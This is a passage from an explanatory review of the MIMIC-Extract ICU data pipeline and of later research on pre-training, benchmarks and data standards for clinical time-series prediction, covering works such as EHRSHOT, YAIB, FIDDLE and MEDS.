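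The mortality task also overlapped with pre-training. Pre-training left out the tasks on imminent death but kept final acuity, whose possible answers include death in the ICU. It also kept comfort-care and do-not-resuscitate orders, which often come shortly before a death. Before it received the 175 patients, the encoder had therefore trained on information about which of all 17,500 patients died.

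This matters most for the smallest samples. With 0.1% of the data, about 17 patients, the pre-trained model's score for predicting death after full fine-tuning was only about 10% below its full-data level, while the score of a model trained from scratch fell by nearly 30%. Seventeen patients would include about one death in the ICU, and a model can't learn much about dying patients from one example, so most of what the pre-trained model used must have come from pre-training. For a rare disease, there may be no such closely related task among those a hospital has already labelled.

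The experiment also did not closely imitate a small hospital. The patients used for fine-tuning were a subset of those used for pre-training, all from the same Boston hospital. A small hospital would have different patients and often different recording habits. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) later tested a pre-trained model on a database the model had not trained on, and also found the approach especially useful when data were scarce.

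The significance tests don't account for all the chance variation in the scores. The team repeated its runs from different random starting weights but always split the patients into the same training and test sets, because each new split would have required another round of tuning. The repeats therefore don't show how much the scores depend on which 2,188 patients were in the test set. The choice of test patients probably doesn't explain the gains of over 20 points, but it could easily change the order of methods that differ by a point or two.

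The largest gains were also specific to the GRU. With few patients, the transformer gained consistently on four tasks (death, comfort-care orders, long stays and next measurements), and the linear model improved slightly on a few. Some of the transformer's results come from a single run.

### Removing women from the fine-tuning data

McDermott and colleagues also tested whether pre-training could protect a model from unrepresentative data. If a hospital's records of a new disease came almost entirely from men, a model trained only on those records might work badly for women, but one pre-trained on both sexes might keep some of what it had learned about women. The team pre-trained on all patients, then removed female patients from the fine-tuning data in stages until none were left.

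Single-task models did not consistently do worse on women, and pre-training did not consistently narrow the gap, although the researchers had expected both. When trained only on men, single-task models had a higher AUROC for men on four tasks and for women on six. The gap, in either direction, averaged 1.5 points for these models, 1.8 with full fine-tuning and 2.3 with decoder-only fine-tuning. The largest gap, 7.9 points in favour of men, was in predicting returns to the ICU with decoder-only fine-tuning.

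These results don't support pre-training as a remedy for biased data, but they are only weak evidence against it. There was little bias to correct, and the team had time to run each model only once. The published gaps are all for models fine-tuned on men alone. Without the gaps for models fine-tuned on both sexes, readers can't tell how much difference removing women from the fine-tuning data made.

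### From an experiment to a benchmark

The preprint tests whether one method works, while the 2021 version provides data and tasks on which other researchers can compare their own methods. Pellegrini, Navab and Kazi describe this benchmark in *Unsupervised pre-training of graph transformers on patient population graphs* (2022). The benchmark covers MIMIC-III and eICU, defines several fine-tuning tasks, and includes two simple pre-training methods as baselines.

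One baseline is the multi-task method from the preprint. The other, masked imputation, resembles BERT's training on hidden words. The code hides the measurements at random times in a patient's stay, and the model learns to fill them in from the rest. For example, if the record has a heart rate of 90 at hour 10 and 110 at hour 12, the model might have to estimate the hidden value at hour 11.

Masked imputation needs no outcomes, so it can use any record with enough measurements, while multi-task pre-training needs a label for every task. Most of those labels, such as the time of a death or discharge, come from the database without a doctor reviewing each case, which is why researchers call the method weakly supervised. But someone still has to choose the outcomes and write the code to extract them. The preprint's team had to modify MIMIC-Extract to add readmissions and the two kinds of care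 order.

Pellegrini and colleagues judged that the benchmark's two methods brought only limited improvements, particularly when more labelled data were available. They were proposing a rival method, but their assessment is consistent with the preprint's small gains on the full data. In a doctoral thesis, *Leveraging Structure and Knowledge in Clinical and Biomedical Representation Learning* (2022), McDermott similarly concluded that techniques borrowed from language processing were not enough for hospital time series, which needed new methods.

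## How others used, repaired and replaced the tools, 2020–2026

Some researchers used MIMIC-Extract directly, and volunteers updated it as its software aged. Other researchers built new tools for newer databases, more hospitals and care outside the ICU.

### Direct use

In *Conditional generation of medical time series for extrapolation to underrepresented populations*, Bing, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) used a slightly modified MIMIC-Extract to train HealthGen, a model that generates synthetic patient records of the kind requested in the 2019 reproducibility audit. The training data had the pipeline's default 34,472 patients and 104 variables, but in 15-minute steps instead of hourly ones. The prediction task also resembled MIMIC-Extract's. A classifier used six hours of data to predict whether a treatment would be active in a four-hour window starting two hours later.

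The team trained this classifier on synthetic records and tested it on real patients. For mechanical ventilation, its AUROC was 76.9, compared with 80.9 when trained on real records and 63.9 when trained on records from the best rival generator. For vasopressors, the drop from real to synthetic records was larger, from 80.1 to 72.2. The synthetic records preserved much of the useful information, but the team gave no formal guarantee of privacy. They checked only that one synthetic patient was not a copy of the three most similar real ones, which is too little evidence for a hospital to publish such records safely.

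The paper describes MIMIC-III as holding the records of 53,423 patients, but that figure is the number of adult ICU stays. Readers can still work out which patients the study included because the team started from the defaults in MIMIC-Extract's shared code.

PyHealth, an open library of prediction models for health data, has a loader for MIMIC-Extract's output. The loader gives each merged variable a single ItemID, so its records do not match the raw database. MIMIC-III has no general code for a rapid infusion of colloid fluid, so the loader uses the code for dextran, one such fluid. A researcher who took the code literally would conclude that all these patients received dextran. In June 2026 the documentation's example still contained the note "TODO: What here?" beside the names of the tables to load, which suggests this part of the library gets little attention.

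The MIMIC-Extract pipeline attracted a fair amount of interest on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In May 2024, Wang and colleagues' repository had 378 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again, and 118 forks, which are copies that users can modify. The MIMIC team's code repository, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists MIMIC-Extract among other useful tools.

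Neither these figures nor citations show how many studies ran the code. For example, Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) cite both MIMIC-Extract and the 2021 pre-training benchmark in *EHRSHOT* but run neither. In their comparison of 11 earlier benchmarks, they credit only the 2021 benchmark with being designed to test models on very few labelled patients.

### Keeping the software running

MIMIC-Extract depends on old versions of other software that newer computers gradually stopped supporting. The code was written for Python 3.6 and version 0.24 of Pandas, a library for handling tables. Wang and colleagues had supplied a file that installs the right versions automatically, but the GitHub user SphtKr reports in *MIMICExtractEasy* that on recent Macs the installer could not find a set of versions that worked together.

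Users also had to set up PostgreSQL, a database system that runs as a separate server, and load all of MIMIC-III into it before they could start. This is routine for a database administrator but an obstacle for a doctor or student who only wants the hourly tables.

SphtKr replaced PostgreSQL with DuckDB, which runs inside the user's program and needs no server. SphtKr also updated the code to work with newer libraries and wrote the PyHealth loader. A user can now build the database with a few commands, although this takes several hours and 25 to 60 gigabytes of disk space.

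These repairs make the pipeline easier to run, but they could change its results. For example, a newer version of Pandas may handle missing values or averages differently. SphtKr's instructions do not include a check that the new tables match the old ones, so a researcher trying to reproduce an older study exactly would have to compare them first.

The original repository had not been abandoned by May 2024. Someone had changed it about two months earlier, and it had 26 open issues, which are users' bug reports or requests for help.

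### Automatic features instead of handmade groups

The handmade ItemID groups were the hardest part of MIMIC-Extract to transfer to another hospital. Tang, Davarmanesh and colleagues tried to avoid them in *Democratizing EHR analyses with FIDDLE* (2020). FIDDLE takes a table in which each row gives a patient, a time, a variable name and a value. It drops rarely recorded variables and sorts most numerical values into five bins. A heart rate might then become five on/off features, one of which shows that the rate was in the highest fifth. Finally, it removes features that are almost constant and merges exact duplicates.

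FIDDLE produces thousands of features, compared with MIMIC-Extract's 104 aggregates, and the user does not have to decide which codes belong together. Tang and colleagues used it to predict death in the hospital, acute respiratory failure and shock. The models' AUROC ranged from 75.7 to 88.6 across the tasks, similar to that of the same kinds of model with MIMIC-Extract. FIDDLE also ran on eICU, for which MIMIC-Extract has no code.

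The result suggests that handmade groups add little accuracy when a hospital records its data consistently, but it does not show that automatic features still work after a change of software. For MIMIC-III, Tang and colleagues used only the 17,710 patients whose records came from MetaVision, the newer of the hospital's two systems, so their models were never tested on a heart rate recorded under an unfamiliar code. Nestor and colleagues did test such a change, and found that two other automatic methods held up less well than handmade groups.

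A hospital with one stable system could therefore reasonably choose FIDDLE and avoid the work. If its codes change, someone still has to match the old codes to new ones with the same meaning.

### Newer data and more hospitals

MIMIC-Extract works only with MIMIC-III, whose records end in 2012. Gupta, Gallamoza and colleagues wrote a pipeline for the newer database, MIMIC-IV (*An Extensive Data Processing Pipeline for MIMIC-IV*, 2022). It lets users choose among many settings, and it trains and evaluates models that predict death, length of stay, readmission or whether a patient has a particular condition. MIMIC-IV's intensive care records all come from MetaVision, so the pipeline did not have to reconcile data from two bedside systems.

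Two and a half years after the final MIMIC-Extract paper, Gupta and colleagues justified their pipeline on the grounds that MIMIC had no standard preprocessing. Their pipeline did not become the standard either. Wornow and colleagues list three separate benchmarks for MIMIC-IV by 2023, two with about 257,000 patients and one with about 216,000.

YAIB (Yet Another ICU Benchmark), which Van de Water, Schmidt and colleagues published in 2024, addressed the reliance on a single hospital. According to the project description in Ecosyste.ms' *yaib* entry, it works with MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV, eICU, the Swiss database HiRID and the Dutch database AmsterdamUMCdb. Its five standard tasks are predicting death, length of stay, kidney function, acute kidney injury and sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

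These databases store measurements differently, so YAIB relies on another package, ricu, to find the same measurement in each one. People have to write the definitions ricu uses, which is the same kind of work that went into MIMIC-Extract's clinical aggregates, extended to several hospitals and countries.

With the data in a common form, a researcher can train a model on one database and test it on another with a single command. That makes it much easier to check what the audit called conceptual replicability, for example, whether a model that predicts death well in Boston also does so in Amsterdam.

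### Does pre-training still help most when data are scarce?

In the 2020 preprint by McDermott and colleagues, pre-training raised the AUROC for predicting death by 21 points with 175 patients but by less than half a point with 17,500. They had pre-trained their model on those same patients. Later studies used different patients and much larger models.

EHRSHOT is the closest successor to the 2021 benchmark. Wornow and colleagues released the records of 6,739 patients treated at Stanford, including care outside the ICU. They also released the weights of CLMBR-T-base, a foundation model that others can adapt to many tasks. It was trained on the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients to predict the next medical code in each record. None of the 11 earlier benchmarks in their comparison included model weights.

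The benchmark has 15 tasks, such as predicting a transfer to the ICU, an abnormal laboratory result or a new diagnosis of pancreatic cancer within a year. For each task, a model receives k patients or time points with the outcome and k without it, where k ranges from 1 to 128. It receives the same number again for choosing its settings. The 2020 preprint's smaller sample has about 13 deaths, so it is roughly comparable to a k of 12 or 16, but with many more survivors.

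Wornow and colleagues compared CLMBR-T-base with gradient boosting on counts of each medical code in a patient's record. The pre-trained model had the higher average score in all four groups of tasks with up to 64 training examples per class, and its advantage was clearest between 8 and 128. With one example per class, neither model learned much. Above 64, the count-based model did better at predicting new diagnoses.

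Wornow and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. A model trained to predict the next code may be poorly suited to forecasting a diagnosis up to a year away. And if a few codes strongly indicate a disease, a simple model can learn that rule directly once it has enough cases. Some estimates are also imprecise. The test set for coeliac disease, for example, included only 13 patients with the condition.

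These results broadly agree with the 2020 finding, but the model was tested at the hospital where it had trained. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* tested a model across databases. Using YAIB, its team trained the model to forecast patients' measurements on two of three databases (MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and eICU), then adapted it to predict death on the third.

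The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects the share of deaths a model detects and the share of its alarms that are correct. A model that guesses at random would score about the percentage of patients who died, not 50.

| Third database | How the model was trained | 1,000 samples | 5,000 samples | 9,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | From scratch | 27.6 | 36.3 | 37.1 |
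| MIMIC-III | Pre-trained, last layer updated | 34.0 | 39.0 | 40.1 |
| MIMIC-III | Pre-trained, all layers updated | 36.2 | 41.9 | 43.6 |
| MIMIC-IV | From scratch | 26.1 | 35.0 | 38.4 |
| MIMIC-IV | Pre-trained, last layer updated | 27.0 | 31.3 | 32.2 |
| MIMIC-IV | Pre-trained, all layers updated | 29.0 | 38.1 | 38.8 |
| eICU | From scratch | 20.9 | 30.1 | 31.6 |
| eICU | Pre-trained, last layer updated | 25.4 | 29.1 | 29.5 |
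| eICU | Pre-trained, all layers updated | 28.4 | 33.9 | 35.2 |

The eICU results are the most convincing because MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same Boston hospital and overlap in time, so a model pre-trained on one may already have learned from some of the patients in the other. On eICU, full fine-tuning gained 7.5 points with 1,000 samples and 3.6 with 9,000. The larger gain with fewer samples fits the earlier pattern, although 3.6 points is still substantial. On MIMIC-III, however, pre-training gave a consistent advantage only above 500 samples. The team compared the model only with other neural networks, so the results do not show whether it would beat gradient boosting.

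Both studies cast doubt on the 2020 preprint's conclusion that updating the whole model is essential. Wornow and colleagues froze all of CLMBR-T-base and trained only a logistic regression on its output, which still beat the count-based model when there were few training examples. On all three databases in the critical care study, updating only the last layer beat training from scratch with 1,000 samples. These results make it more likely that the preprint's frozen models did badly because their decoders had too little training.

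*Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders* (Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues, 2026) raises the question of whether a model needs to pre-train on hospital records at all. The team turned each EHRSHOT patient's record into a plain list of medical events, with the most recent instance of each. They gave the list to Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a general language model that converts text into numbers, and trained a logistic regression on those numbers.

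With all the labelled data, the language model and CLMBR-T-base both had an average AUROC of 76.9. Combining their outputs raised it to 78.8. But gradient boosting on an improved set of counts, which included test values and the timing of events, scored 77.7 with no pre-training. The differences between the three separate methods are well within the margin of error.

On the Stanford data, the advantage of pre-training again faded as labels became more plentiful. With eight patients or time points of each kind, the language model did significantly better than the counts on 8 of the 15 tasks and worse on none. With 64 of each, it did better on one and worse on two.

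Hegselmann and colleagues found a different pattern among 387,464 participants in the UK Biobank, a health study. With eight examples of each kind, the language model significantly beat the counts on only 2 of 25 tasks and lost on one. With all the data, it won on eight and lost on three. This may be partly because real differences are harder to detect when scores vary a lot between small samples. The team also thinks gradient boosting struggled because some outcomes were very rare. The amount of labelled data does not by itself determine how much a hospital will gain from pre-training.

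The language model had an advantage in the Biobank because it reads descriptions of medical codes instead of relying on a fixed list. CLMBR-T-base could use only 16% of the Biobank's codes, and its average score was 73.6, compared with 75.1 for the language model. When the team restricted the language model to the same codes, it scored 74.3, so about half of its lead came from the codes that CLMBR-T-base could not use. However, the language model needed almost 22 hours of computing time to process the EHRSHOT data, while CLMBR-T-base needed six minutes.

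### A common format, and continued fragmentation

Researchers still had to write new code for every new database, even to run the same model. Arnrich, Choi and colleagues proposed the Medical Event Data Standard (MEDS) in 2024 to reduce this work. It stores a record as a list of events, each with a patient, a time, a code and, if there is one, a numerical value. A heart rate of 88 at three in the morning would be one event. Once a hospital has converted its data, any program written for MEDS can read it.

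Ten people wrote the proposal, including McDermott but not Ghassemi. The other authors included developers of YAIB and EHRSHOT, as well as Tom Pollard, who had worked on MIMIC-III and led the eICU paper. Several groups that had built separate tools had agreed on one format. Researchers have since used it to compare foundation models developed at different healthcare institutions and to test how well those models transfer to new data.

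MEDS standardises the layout of the data but not the meaning of the codes. If someone converted MIMIC-III to MEDS, ItemIDs 211 and 220045 could remain two unrelated codes for heart rate. A model trained on the older records could still fail on the newer ones unless the researcher merged the codes or used a model that reads their descriptions. Researchers still have to choose which patients to include and how much gap time to leave.

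Many studies still prepare the data in their own way. In *Medical irregular multivariate time series forecasting*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested a new forecasting method on five datasets, including MIMIC-III. They prepared MIMIC-III as Biloš and colleagues had, which gave 23,457 patients and 96 variables, compared with 34,472 patients and 104 variables in MIMIC-Extract. They used 8,214 of the more than 139,000 patients in eICU.

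They had good reason not to use MIMIC-Extract's standard tables. Their method is meant to learn from the irregular times at which staff take measurements, and hourly averages remove most of that information. They also ran every competing method on the same patients, so their paper's comparisons are fair. But a reader can't directly compare their MIMIC-III results with those of a study that used MIMIC-Extract.
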